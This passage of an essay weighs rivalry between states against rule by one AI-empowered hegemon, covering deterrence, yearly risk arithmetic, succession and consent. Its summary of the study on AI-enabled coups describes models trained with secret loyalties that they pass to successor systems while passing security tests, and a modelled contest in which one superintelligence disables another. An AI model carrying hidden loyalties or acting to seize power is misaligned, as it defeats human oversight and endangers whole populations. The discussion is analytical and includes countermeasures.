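The case for enforcement is strongest when a few people could do enormous damage and fear of punishment doesn't deter them. Bostrom thinks more than one person in a million may belong to this group, which would be more than 8,000 people worldwide. Dissuading half of them would help little. Nobody knows whether a given technology would need one such person to cause devastation, or a thousand, or a million. If the required number is equally likely to fall in any of six orders of magnitude, halving the group prevents devastation in only about 5 per cent of cases. If the range is three orders of magnitude, the figure is 10 per cent.

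Someone who wants to destroy a city also needs the means. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and trained scientists but failed to produce an effective biological weapon. The case shows that such people exist and that lack of skill has so far limited the harm they can do. Advanced AI could remove that limit by giving them expert help.

Governments can make such weapons harder to obtain without watching everyone. For example, they can require background checks in certain laboratories, and they can have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine. Bostrom recommends both measures but doesn't consider them a general solution, because some future weapon might need only materials that everybody already has. Ordinary national authorities can enforce these measures, but a single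 careless country could undermine them.

Resilience limits the damage an attack does. Suppose a pathogen would kill 20 per cent of the world's population, but masks, clean air and quickly produced vaccines would reduce this to 5 per cent. The attack would still be one of the worst events in history, but the death toll would be below Bostrom's threshold for devastation, and society would have a chance to recover and prepare better. Resilience is therefore a serious alternative to enforced restraint if attacks are rare. It is a weaker one if thousands of people can each start a pandemic, because society may not survive repeated attacks.

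Norms help more with governments than with terrorists. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even though several nuclear-armed states have fought opponents that could not retaliate with one. Fear of retaliation can't fully explain this, and part of the reason is probably that leaders have come to regard using such weapons as unacceptable. But a norm against using a weapon is easier to follow than a norm against developing a technology with large commercial benefits. A superintelligence might also cause a disaster without anyone deciding to use it as a weapon.

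Restraint also doesn't have to last forever if a good defence eventually arrives. "Lasting" in the premise may mean a decade for one technology and centuries for another, and rivals are much more likely to keep an agreement for a decade than for centuries.

### Whether rivals can restrain each other

People who expect rivalry to end in a single power often cite history. At the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, the Holy Roman Empire contained about 300 largely independent states. About seven countries now cover that territory, and most belong to both the European Union and NATO. Bostrom sees a similar trend over a longer period, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations.

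Political units have grown larger in some places and periods, but this doesn't show that the last step, from several great powers to one, is likely. In Europe, several great powers competed for centuries, and every attempt to dominate the continent failed. The number of states worldwide has also risen since 1945. The United Nations began with 51 members and now has 193, largely because European empires broke up. States have joined more international organisations over the same period without handing over control of their armies.

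Russell based his expectation of the last step on a comparison, quoted by Trainer, between nuclear weapons and the artillery that let medieval kings destroy the castles of rebellious barons. The comparison is misleading because a country with a few surviving nuclear weapons can destroy its attacker's capital, which a baron could not do after losing his castle.

The nuclear peace has depended on the same weak defences that, according to this argument, should make rivalry intolerable. Each side knows that it can't block the other's retaliation, so weak defences can make a few cautious states more careful. They become much more dangerous when many groups have the weapons, when some don't fear retaliation, or when a state can destroy its rival's weapons before the rival can use them.

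Bostrom finds the Cold War less reassuring. Both sides knew they risked annihilation and would have saved more than ten trillion dollars by disarming, but after decades of effort they had achieved only limited reductions. Rivals have been much better at stopping each other from using nuclear weapons than from having them. This matters for AI because building a superintelligence may itself be dangerous, whatever its owners intend to do with it.

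#### Russell's failed forecast

Russell made a testable version of the argument in his 1950 essay *The Future of Mankind*. He predicted that, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs", one of three things would happen before the end of the century, none of which did: the end of human life, a collapse of civilisation into barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or the unification of the world under a single government with a monopoly on all the major weapons of war.

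In 2000 the United States did not have the monopoly of major weapons that Russell's third possibility required, though some people defend his forecast by pointing out that the country had no serious rival. Russia alone still had thousands of nuclear warheads, and the United States could not have disarmed Russia or China without risking a nuclear war.

Writers have offered several explanations for his mistake. Lackey finds that Russell never analysed mutual deterrence. By the late 1960s both superpowers could retaliate after a surprise attack, partly because they had missiles on submarines that an enemy could not find. The first of these submarines were already under construction when Russell published his main book on nuclear war in 1959. UnHerd (2021), an online magazine, gives a partly humorous list that includes mutual assured destruction, most countries' view that a full nuclear arsenal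 was not worth the expense, people's tendency to muddle through, and luck. In 1983, for example, a Soviet warning system reported an American attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

Replying to readers of the 2026 essay, its author thought that Russell had overestimated the pace of technological progress. On this view, the balance lasted because military technology slowed down and nobody developed a reliable defence against missiles. One reader objected that bombs had become vastly more powerful, and by 1954 the United States had indeed tested one about a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The same reader pointed to the ABM Treaty, in which the two rivals agreed to limit missile defences, although Russell had thought that rivals could not restrain each other for long.

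How much the forecast's failure applies to AI depends on why it failed. If deterrence and treaties kept the peace, rivals may be able to keep it again, as long as AI doesn't let one side disarm the other. If the main reason was that few countries wanted or could afford nuclear weapons, the nuclear record is weak evidence about a technology that anyone can copy. If the reason was luck, the record offers no reassurance about AI.

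The failure of Russell's prediction is strong evidence against a confident version of his view but weak evidence against a cautious one. Suppose that in 1950 someone thought two views equally likely, one giving a 90 per cent chance that one of the three outcomes would happen by 2000 and the other a 20 per cent chance. When none of them happened, their confidence in the first view should have fallen from 50 to 11 per cent, or perhaps slightly less far, since nobody would be alive to notice if the first outcome had happened. But the essay puts the real chance at about 50 per cent, in which case there was an even chance that none of the three would happen.

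### Several powers or one

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that several powers could be safer than one, though the powers they discuss are superintelligent AIs, not states. Their draft paper is about what they call the polarity problem, which is whether one such AI or several will shape the future. In their example, each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and they may be able to protect it by bargaining and forming alliances, as small states do.

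The example depends on how many aligned AIs humanity needs. The table assumes that each AI's alignment is independent of the others'.

| Number of AIs | Chance that at least one is aligned | Chance that at least a third are aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 20 | 88% | 0.2% |

Suppose each AI independently has about a one-in-ten chance of being aligned. If one aligned AI is enough to protect humanity, having more AIs makes a good outcome much more likely. If a third of them must be aligned, having more AIs makes a good outcome almost impossible, because the aligned share gets close to a tenth as their number grows. The assumption of independence is doubtful, since shared training methods could make the AIs all aligned or all misaligned, in which case their number makes no difference.

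Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also acknowledge that the AIs might fight each other. Humanity could then suffer as a bystander in a long war, even if some of the AIs were trying to protect it. The two authors tentatively prefer several AIs, but accept that someone who expects persistent conflict could reasonably prefer to gamble on a single AI.

Similar considerations apply to states. A minority of decent governments can shelter refugees, share information and resist bad governments, which would be impossible if one bad government ruled everyone. But reckless governments can start a nuclear war even if they are a minority. A world with several powers is therefore safer than one with a single dominant state if good governments can protect people more effectively than bad ones can endanger them. This is more likely when weapons favour defence.

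#### Which outcome is more likely

Preferring several powers does not make them likely to survive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a contest in which the first AI tries to disable the second before it can defend itself. The first succeeds if

attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how long after the first AI the second one appears. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3 and the lag is 15, the second AI is ready on day 18 and survives. If the attack takes 6 days and the lag is 60, the second AI appears far too late. The time that an AI needs to become powerful has no effect, because the model assumes that it is the same for both.

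They argue provisionally that defence will take longer than attack, and that the lag between leading developers will be longer than the time an attacker needs. Either condition is enough for the first AI to win. The outcome they consider safer may therefore be the less likely one, unless people change the odds, for example by reducing the lag.

This model does not transfer easily to the United States and China, because China already has nuclear weapons, which give it a partial defence before any contest over superintelligence begins. But the model does show that one rival could overturn a balance if its lead lasted long enough for it to use.

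### How small yearly risks add up

The word "indefinitely" in premise 3 makes rivals' task much harder. Suppose restraint between them has a 1 per cent chance of breaking down catastrophically each year. The chance of a breakdown within a century is then about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99^100). If the annual risk falls over time, however, the total risk can be far lower.

| Yearly risk | Total after 50 years | Total after 100 years | Total after 300 years |
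|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 39% | 63% | 95% |
| 1%, halving every 50 years | 39% | 53% | 63% |
| 1%, halving every 10 years | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 0.1%, constant | 5% | 10% | 26% |

If the yearly risk of a breakdown halves every decade, nearly all the danger comes in the first few decades, and the total risk stays near 18 per cent no matter how long the rivalry lasts. Rivals can therefore survive indefinitely without ever bringing the risk to zero, as long as it falls fast enough that the yearly risks add up to a finite sum. A constant risk, however small, adds up without limit, so a breakdown eventually becomes almost certain.

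Nobody knows which row describes the real world. The world has gone 77 years without a nuclear war between great powers since a second state acquired nuclear weapons in 1949. If the risk had been a constant 3 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding such a war for that long would have been only about 10 per cent, so 3 per cent looks too high. At 1 per cent a year, the chance would have been 46 per cent, so the record is quite compatible with a risk that would probably lead to such a war within the next century.

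There is reason to think the risk can fall. The number of nuclear warheads has dropped from about 70,000 at the Cold War peak to around 12,000, and governments have learned from earlier crises. Better verification and faster communication could reduce the risk further. But new technology can also raise it, and AI may be doing so now. For falling risk to keep rival states safe, cooperation has to improve fast enough to stay ahead of new dangers for as long as they keep appearing.

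Uncertainty about the yearly risk also lowers the total risk over a century. Suppose someone puts the yearly risk at 1 per cent because they think it is equally likely to be 2 per cent or zero. The chance of a breakdown within a century is then 43 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if the yearly risk were known to be 1 per cent. The calculation with a constant 1 per cent is therefore too pessimistic for anyone who believes that rivalry between great powers might be fundamentally stable.

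The same arithmetic applies to a hegemon. A coup, a bad successor or a harmful ideology could lead a tolerable hegemon to do terrible and irreversible harm. If the chance of this is 0.5 per cent a year, the risk over a century is 39 per cent, well below the 63 per cent for rivals with a yearly risk of 1 per cent. But rival states already exist, whereas a hegemon would first have to defeat or intimidate other states. If that process carried a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe, the hegemon's total risk would rise to 64 per cent and its advantage over a century would disappear.

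A hegemon, too, can remain safe indefinitely only if its yearly risk falls. Bostrom suggests that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies might make a singleton permanently stable by preventing internal challenges. These technologies would protect its power whether it governed well or badly. If such a hegemon had a constant chance of turning bad, it would eventually do so, and nobody could remove it.

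## Moral and practical problems of rule by one state

A hegemon could lose its power or its safety policy through a disputed succession, an election, a coalition of rivals, commitments it could not sustain, or a coup. AI would make several of these less likely, but often by removing the means people have used to restrain bad governments. A hegemon that lasted would also have to justify its power over people who never chose it.

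### Succession and elections

The Mongol Empire was still expanding when its ruler, Möngke, died in 1259 without a settled heir. Two of his brothers fought a four-year civil war over the throne, and the empire broke into four states. A similar struggle in a state with the world's only superintelligence would be far more dangerous, because each faction would want to control the AI and might use it against the other.

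Elections usually prevent such wars, but they also bring in leaders who want different policies. A country that limits its leaders to eight years will have at least 12 handovers in a century. If each new leader has a 95 per cent chance of keeping a safety policy, the policy has a 54 per cent chance of surviving all 12. A later leader could restore it, but by then a company might have trained a model that nobody can control.

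Autocrats tend to stay in power longer, so there are fewer handovers, but each is riskier. An autocrat has reason not to name a strong successor, who might try to take power early. AI could remove this problem if a ruler left instructions that AI systems would carry out indefinitely. But this would also remove one of the main ways dictatorships improve, which is a change of ruler. Three weeks after Stalin died in March 1953, his successors ordered the release of about 1.2 million prisoners.

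### Rivals and overextension

States that feel threatened by the same power often ally against it even if they dislike each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did against Nazi Germany. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* argues that would-be hegemons such as Napoleon's France and Imperial Japan succeeded at first because they moved faster than their opponents could organise, and failed once their expansion slowed. On this view, a state that reached superintelligence quickly could become too strong to stop before a coalition formed. A transition that took decades would give China and smaller powers time to respond.

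The examples are all states that were conquering their neighbours. No comparable coalition formed against the United States after 1991, although it was much stronger than any rival. One likely reason is that few governments expected it to invade them. A restrained hegemon might therefore face little organised opposition, but other states would find its restraint harder to trust if they had lost the means to resist.

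Overextension can end a hegemon's dominance even if no coalition forms against it. In February 1947 Britain told the United States that it could no longer afford to support Greece and Turkey, and it gave up India that August. An AI hegemon might have much lower costs, since automated inspectors and soldiers would need no pensions. One reader of the same post also suggests that copies of a single AI could coordinate much better than people do. Large organisations would then lose less to internal disagreement as they grew, although every copy would share the same flaws.

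Cheap enforcement would also remove a reason for moderation. A government that has to pay soldiers to police a distant country will ask whether it needs to. If AI did the work for almost nothing, the dominant state could extend its rules from dangerous laboratories to trade, speech or religion.

### A seizure of power inside the dominant state

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers avoided using force. Legislators got inside and voted to end martial law about two and a half hours after he declared it.

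Rulers have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, delay or warn others. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a study for the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this check. The study considers AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. It identifies three ways advanced AI could help a small group take over a country, including a stable democracy.

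**Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state could insist that military AI obey the commander-in-chief. Developers might train it to follow both the law and the leader's orders without specifying which comes first, especially if war seemed close and the armed forces wanted the system quickly. Some systems might then obey illegal orders. Loyal AI in the civil service could help a government watch its critics, and strikes would be much less effective if AI could do the strikers' jobs.

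**Secret loyalty.** A chief executive whose company had replaced its engineers with obedient AI could order the AI to build a hidden loyalty into the next model. That model could pass the loyalty on when it designed its successor. Eventually the armed forces might buy drones that passed every security test and later fought for the executive.

**Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials might keep the most capable AI for themselves, citing security. Davidson and colleagues calculate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of an AI that needed as much computation as a human brain. The range is wide mainly because estimates of the brain's computation vary. They also cite Davidson's estimate of a 40 per cent chance that, once AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would produce three years of progress in four months. Anyone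 with sole access during those months could get far ahead of everyone who might stop them.

Controlling a fraction of a country's military robots could be enough to stage a coup. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way.

Davidson and colleagues describe scenarios and do not claim to know how many leaders would attempt them. Researchers have already trained models to hide a goal until they can act on it, but Davidson and colleagues say the deception that developers can train into current systems is basic and easy to discover. Better tests might continue to catch it. Davidson and colleagues think countermeasures could make the risk very low if work on them starts early. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers, prevent any one person from commanding enough of it to stage a coup, and have independent experts examine models for hidden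 loyalties.

Machines could also be better than people at refusing illegal orders. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Davidson proposes building AI that follows the law instead of a president or chief executive, and reports suspicious activity to several powerful people. Unlike with a soldier, the threat of a court martial would not deter such a system from refusing. But it would have to recognise illegal orders, which is difficult if its commander gives it false information or if courts and legislators disagree about the law.

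Governments may also prefer AI that does not refuse. According to the Toda Peace Institute's *When the Guardrails Come Off*, Anthropic lost American government business after it insisted on explicit limits on how its models could be used, and the Pentagon turned to OpenAI. A supplier's refusal does little to restrain a government that can easily find another supplier. OpenAI says that, like Anthropic, it opposes mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but the deployment is classified, so no independent observer can check whether OpenAI's safeguards work.

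#### From one country to the world

A coup in a hegemon would put the plotters in charge of whatever the hegemon used to control other countries, whereas other governments are free to oppose a coup in an ordinary country. A hegemon is therefore a much larger prize for plotters than any of the great powers it replaced. *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post by the same researchers, suggests that the best strategy for someone who wanted to rule the world might be to first take over the country that leads in AI.

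The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, distinguishes an "AI dictatorship" run by a state from one run by a company that has become too powerful to regulate. It cites a 2017 email in which two of OpenAI's founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, worried that Elon Musk could become a dictator if he controlled the company that built AGI.

*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* takes the argument further and predicts a global dictatorship whichever country builds superintelligence first. In its scenario, the head of a project at DARPA, an American military research agency, decides to take power. The president sends troops to capture the data centres, and the superintelligence defeats them. The prediction depends on two conditions: a single system must be stronger than all opposition, and it must obey one person. If several groups had comparable AI, or if the system refused,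 the plot could fail. But a state that wanted unchallengeable dominance would already be trying to build a system with no equal, which would meet the first condition.

### Why a secure hegemon is hard to correct

Most measures that would protect a hegemon from overthrow would also protect its mistakes.

| Protective measure | Danger it reduces | What people lose |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and officials replaced by loyal AI | Mutiny and strikes | Subordinates who refuse bad orders |
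| Constant surveillance | Plots and secret laboratories | The ability to organise opposition |
| No advanced AI for other states | A hostile coalition | Outside help against abuse |
| Rules that AI enforces permanently | A successor who drops the safety policy | The chance to repeal a bad rule |

The loss is greatest when the rulers do not know that they are wrong. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials reported enormous harvests that did not exist, and the government took grain based on those reports. Tens of millions of people starved. The government punished critics who could have corrected the error earlier, but it eventually changed course because it could not ignore hungry people and alarmed officials forever. A government that did not depend on its people or officials for income or security could persist in such an error for longer.

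A hegemon could avoid some of this by securing its control of dangerous technology while keeping its leaders easy to remove. Britain and the United States have changed governments many times without losing control of their nuclear weapons. But nuclear weapons can't help a leader win an election or arrest a judge, while superintelligence could be used against domestic opponents as well as foreign ones, so departing leaders would have to hand over a tool that could keep them in office.

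### Consent

About 155 million people voted in the American presidential election of 2024, less than 2 per cent of the world's population. Donald Trump won the three states that decided it by a combined total of about 230,000 votes. If the United States set the rules on AI for everyone, a shift of opinion in a few American cities could change them for eight billion people. If China set them, neither its own citizens nor foreigners could object through a competitive election.

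Defenders of a hegemon can reply that nobody consented to rivalry between states either. People in Brazil and Nigeria have no vote on whether the United States and China race to build superintelligence, though a disaster would kill them too. This is a good reply to anyone who treats that rivalry as the legitimate default, but it supports giving those people a say, which a hegemon would not necessarily do.

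Another reply is that people would agree to a hegemon if they understood the danger. Rulers easily believe this about themselves, so it helps to imagine the roles reversed. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* argues that if China were about to build superintelligence first, American security would be "deeply and existentially threatened", whether or not Beijing could control it. An American who accepts this can hardly expect Chinese citizens to welcome an American monopoly as good for them.

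Governments could consent on their citizens' behalf by treaty, but how much a signature counts as consent depends on what would have happened if the government had refused. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by the unlawful threat or use of force. A country that joined a safety regime because it would otherwise have lost its power grid would not have meaningfully consented.

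Smaller countries have more bargaining power before any state is dominant. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting ...* advises democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to bargain while the United States needs their help to stay ahead of China. They would lose that leverage once the contest was over, so any promises they wanted, such as access to AI or a right to inspect American laboratories, would have to be in place by then and hard for Washington to withdraw.

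### Domination

The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in their life at will, even if that power is never used. A slave with a kind master may do as they please, but only because the master allows it. Pettit calls freedom from such power *non-domination*. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies the idea to rule by a benevolent superintelligence and concludes that such a ruler would still dominate citizens who had no effective way to contest its decisions.

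States can dominate each other in the same way. Finland kept its democracy and market economy during the Cold War, and the Soviet Union never occupied it. But Finland turned down American aid under the Marshall Plan in 1947 to avoid angering Moscow, and for decades many of its politicians and editors were careful about what they said about the Soviet Union because they knew what it could do to their country.

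Republican political thinkers, who build on this idea of freedom and have no connection with the American party, have extended it to international politics. Lanoszka (2013), in *Beyond Consent and Coercion*, uses it to study hierarchies among states. *Digital Domination* (2025) notes that republican thinkers also want to protect states from foreign domination, because a government that has to please an outside power cannot fully answer to its own citizens. Lanoszka's earlier draft, *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness*, recounts the distinction Snidal drew in 1985 between benevolent and coercive leadership. On the republican view, even a benevolent hegemon would dominate other states if it could become coercive whenever it liked.

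Deudney argues in *Bounding Power* that people's security is threatened both by anarchy and by hierarchy, in which nobody restrains their ruler. A hegemon would reduce the first danger by increasing the second. The argument therefore supports arrangements that bind the powerful as well as the weak, including power-sharing among states.

Non-domination is a demanding standard. Nuclear-armed states can already destroy most other countries, so much of the world is dominated to some degree. The objection also depends on what the hegemon could do unchecked. A hegemon that could only inspect large data centres, and had to defend its decisions before judges it did not appoint, would dominate other countries much less than one that could disable their economies. But in the strongest version of the safety argument, the hegemon must be able to overcome any resistance, and it is hard to see how anyone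 could make it obey those judges.

### Whose values, and for how long

*Lock-in* means fixing values or institutions so firmly that later generations cannot change them. Past rulers could not achieve it for long, because they died and their successors had different ideas. AI systems need not age, and engineers could compare copies to detect any change in their goals. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2023 argument by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman that AGI would make it possible to preserve a set of values indefinitely. Other states could still intervene if a ruler controlled only one state, but a ruler who controlled the world would not face that obstacle.

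In 1900 Britain ruled almost a quarter of the world's people. It did not let women vote in parliamentary elections, and its courts imprisoned men for having sex with men. Many educated Britons thought their country was the most advanced in the world. If they had been able to make their values permanent, they might have done so with good intentions. People today probably hold some beliefs that their descendants will find just as wrong, and cannot know which ones.

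Such errors are easier to notice when there are several independent states. East and West Germany began with a similar culture and history, and after forty years anyone could see which system had served its people better. A world with one set of institutions would lack this kind of comparison. A dominant state could allow other countries to experiment, but it would decide which experiments were acceptable.

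Some rules may deserve to last, and few people would regret a permanent ban on engineered pandemics. A hegemon that enforced a short list of bans and left everything else open would put much less at risk than one that decided how people should live. But even a short list needs interpretation, and the hegemon might stretch a ban on dangerous AI to cover any computer that dissidents could use without supervision.

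Rivalry does not guarantee an open future either. Two authoritarian superpowers could agree never to interfere with each other, and each could lock in its own values at home. If one later reformed, however, its example could encourage or deter reform in the other.

### Force on the way to dominance

A state could become a hegemon by producing better AI, refusing to sell chips to rivals, sabotaging their laboratories or going to war with them. Some of these methods need much more justification than others. A country does not usually wrong another by refusing to sell it something, though it may if the other's hospitals have come to depend on the supply. Sabotage damages another country's property and can kill people. The UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's permission, and a rival's research project is not an armed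 attack.

Someone who thinks extinction is likely may regard this law as outdated. Suppose a war to establish a hegemon would kill 50 million people, about 0.6 per cent of the world's population. If only people now alive count, the war would be worth fighting if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.6 percentage points. A 10 per cent chance that the war escalated and killed 2 billion people would raise the threshold to about 3 points. Counting future generations would lower the threshold again, perhaps to almost nothing.

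This reasoning would permit enormous wars for the sake of small differences in risk that nobody can measure. The government that wanted to fight would also be estimating the risk. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq largely to remove weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. A rival could use the same reasoning to justify attacking the would-be hegemon, so a rule that allowed such wars would make both sides more likely to start one.

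A narrower case for force is more plausible. Destroying a laboratory could be justified if it were about to release a system that would probably kill everyone and nothing else could stop the release. That would not entitle the attacker to govern the laboratory's country afterwards or to disarm it permanently.

### The case for a secure and well-informed ruler

Seth Herd argues that absolute power would make its holder better, although most people assume the opposite. He makes this case in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, a debate on the LessWrong forum with a writer who uses the name cousin_it. His argument concerns individuals and small groups who control an obedient superintelligence, but it is also relevant to a dominant state, since such people might end up running one.

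Herd thinks most people feel more goodwill than ill will towards others, and behave worse when they are threatened. Rulers have always been insecure, and many crushed potential rivals because losing power could mean death. They also needed their subjects' labour and taxes, and their advisers told them what they wanted to hear. A ruler with a loyal and honest superintelligence would have no rival to fear and no need to exploit anyone. Making everyone rich would cost such a ruler almost nothing, so even slight goodwill would be enough reason to do it. The ruler would also have centuries to hear criticism and reconsider. The superintelligence would give honest advice, and could have exposed the false harvest reports of 1958 immediately.

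Herd puts the chance of a truly horrible ruler at 1 to 10 per cent, and thinks a small cooperative group would be safer than one person. Giving many people AI that could invent weapons seems worse to Herd, because the most vicious of them might strike first. Even so, Herd would rather slow AI development than build an obedient superintelligence.

Some historical evidence supports this. Fear of rivals contributed to Stalin's purges, and bad information made several famines much worse. But cousin_it points to King Leopold II, who treated Belgians well while his agents in the Congo killed and mutilated people to obtain rubber. Leopold was secure in both places but behaved far worse where nobody could hold him to account. Herd can answer that Leopold wanted money, which a ruler with superintelligence would not need to take from anyone. cousin_it replies that a ruler who does not need people might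 prefer to use their land for something else, as American settlers did with Native American land.

Information helps only a ruler who wants it. cousin_it expects rulers to demand an AI that agrees with them, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that governments resist limits set by AI suppliers. A reader of the debate doubts that comfort would make anyone reflect, and compares the ruler to a three-year-old whose every request is granted. Another notes that people who are physically safe still worry about what others think of them. Herd responds that governing well is the easiest way to be admired, but accepts that a ruler could have the AI make everyone think highly of the ruler, and believes this need not be very harmful. However, it would seriously weaken Herd's argument, which relies on the ruler hearing honest criticism.

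#### Who would gain such power

The average person's goodwill matters less than the goodwill of the people likely to gain absolute power. Herd thinks that fewer than 1 per cent of people are sadistic towards most others, but agrees that malevolent people are overrepresented in positions of power. If 1 per cent of people were malevolent and each was 11 times as likely as a non-malevolent person to gain absolute power, 10 per cent of absolute rulers would be malevolent. If each was 30 times as likely, the figure would be 23 per cent.

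The way leaders gain power also affects what kind of person ends up ruling. Herd points out that voters and colleagues often reward people who seem trustworthy. A coup instead selects for people who are willing to break the law and betray their colleagues. Decent leaders who could seize power mostly choose not to, so few of them would be among those who end up ruling.

Succession is a further problem, because if each ruler had a 5 per cent chance of being horrible, a line of ten would have a 40 per cent chance of including at least one horrible ruler. Herd's argument therefore works best for a single ruler who never leaves, since that ruler has time to improve and the world takes the risk only once. But a bad result would also last longest in that case.

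### Extinction against lost self-government

The simplest defence of a hegemon is that people can recover from losing their freedom but not from extinction. Poland lost its independence in 1795 and regained it in 1918. India became independent after nearly two centuries of British rule. According to this argument, if a hegemon would save everyone's life, its subjects could seek voting rights later.

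This is a strong argument against accepting a high risk of extinction to avoid a temporary loss of independence. But Poland and India regained independence because their rulers could lose wars, run short of money or change their minds. A state made dominant by AI might be able to prevent all of these. The more secure its rule, the closer it comes to being as irreversible as extinction, though people would still be alive and might live well.

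The comparison also depends on how likely the hegemon is to end in tyranny or extinction. Suppose survival under free governments is worth 100, a tolerable hegemon 80, a permanent tyranny 10 and extinction 0. A hegemon with a 5 per cent chance of extinction and a 5 per cent chance of tyranny, and which is otherwise tolerable, is worth 72.5 on average. Rivalry that otherwise leaves people free is better unless its risk of extinction exceeds 27.5 per cent. If the hegemon's chance of tyranny is 20 per cent, that threshold rises to 38 per cent.

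Other people will choose different values, and someone who thinks free rivalry would soon produce tyrannies of its own should give it less than 100. The example still shows why the danger of extinction alone cannot settle the matter. A supporter of hegemony needs to show that it would greatly reduce that danger and that the chance of permanent tyranny is small, but the evidence on both points is poor.

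### Whether the kind of government matters

A democratic hegemon would have courts, journalists and elections that could expose abuses and replace leaders, but these protect its own citizens better than people abroad. Belgium had an elected parliament throughout Leopold's rule of the Congo, which he held as a personal possession from 1885. Parliament did take the colony away from him, but only in 1908, after a long campaign led largely by people in Britain. A hegemon could more easily ignore such foreign pressure.

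cousin_it also cites famine in India, which killed many millions under British rule. Independent India has had severe food shortages, but nothing like the Bengal famine of 1943, in which around three million people died. Britain was a democracy at the time. Its ministers answered to British voters, and nobody in Bengal could vote them out.

Dominance would also change a democracy that achieved it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) argues that the United States cannot beat China at centralisation, and would give up what distinguishes it by trying. Davidson warns in an interview with Gultasli, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, that democratic institutions may struggle to govern technology that changes at machine speed. Elections happen only every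 few years, so they are a slow check on leaders whose power could grow enormously in months.

An authoritarian hegemon could keep to a safety policy for decades without having to win votes for it. But its officials would have more reason to hide accidents than officials in a democracy, and its citizens would have fewer ways to remove a leader who became dangerous. It would also start with many of the tools of control that a democracy would have to build. The risk of permanent tyranny is therefore higher than under a democratic hegemon, though an authoritarian government run by a committee whose members retire regularly would be less dangerous than one run by a single person for life.

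A constitution could improve either kind of state if it bound the AI as well as the officials. It could require the hegemon's AI systems to refuse to help anyone cancel an election, and it could give foreign governments a right to challenge the hegemon's decisions. These limits would have to be in place before leaders had AI that could help them get around the limits, because leaders would have little reason to accept any afterwards.

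Someone would still have to decide who could amend the constitution. If the dominant state could amend it alone, other countries would depend on its goodwill, as Pettit's slave depends on a kind master. If nobody could amend it, the drafters' mistakes would be permanent. Requiring other states' agreement would avoid both problems, but the dominant state would no longer rule alone.

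## Dominance held jointly by several states

A dominant state that needed other governments' agreement to change its rules would be sharing its power with them. The argument for a hegemon requires an enforcer that nobody can defy, but several states could own that enforcer together. They would cooperate with each other and dominate everyone else. Rejecting rule by one state therefore does not require relying on voluntary treaties.

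The five permanent members of the UN Security Council already hold this kind of power formally, but each can veto action against itself. The hardest problem for joint dominance is therefore cheating by a member of the group. A member with a veto could secretly resume AI development the group had banned and, if the others found out, block every penalty.

### What a veto protects

The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have removed the UN Security Council veto over punishments for atomic violations, and the Soviet Union rejected it. The European Union has a weaker version of the same idea, under which members can suspend a government's voting rights if all the others agree. When the EU began proceedings against Poland in 2017 and Hungary in 2018, each government promised to vote against suspending the other, which would have been enough to block the suspension. Neither lost its voting rights.

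A veto gives little protection to a state that depends on the other members. In 1956 Britain and France joined Israel in attacking Egypt and vetoed Security Council action. The United States then refused to support the falling pound, and Britain agreed to a ceasefire a week after its veto. No state had similar leverage over the United States when it invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Council's approval. A useful test of any joint arrangement is whether the other members could stop one that broke the rules without needing a vote.

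Four proposals for AI differ a good deal on this.

| Proposal | Who decides | Who could block a penalty | Who enforces | Who shares the gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entente of democracies | Members, with no fixed procedure | In practice, the United States | Members, through chip supplies and military strength | Members and countries that accept their terms |
| Convention on the intelligence explosion | Delegates, with the United States probably having the last word | Probably the United States | Depends on the treaties they draft | Depends on the treaties they draft |
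| Plan A | The United States and China | Neither, because each can retaliate alone | Each, by destroying the other's data centres | All participating countries |
| European-led coalition | A joint body and its member states | More than about 70 per cent of members acting together | The body, groups of members and, as a last resort, single states | Members, partly according to population and need |

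### An entente of democracies

Dario Amodei's "entente" strategy starts with a coalition of democracies that seeks a clear lead in AI, "even just a temporary one". According to *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, members would control the supply chain, build AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking machines away from authoritarian states. They would then offer the benefits of AI to countries that stopped competing with them. Each country that accepted would leave the remaining rivals more isolated.

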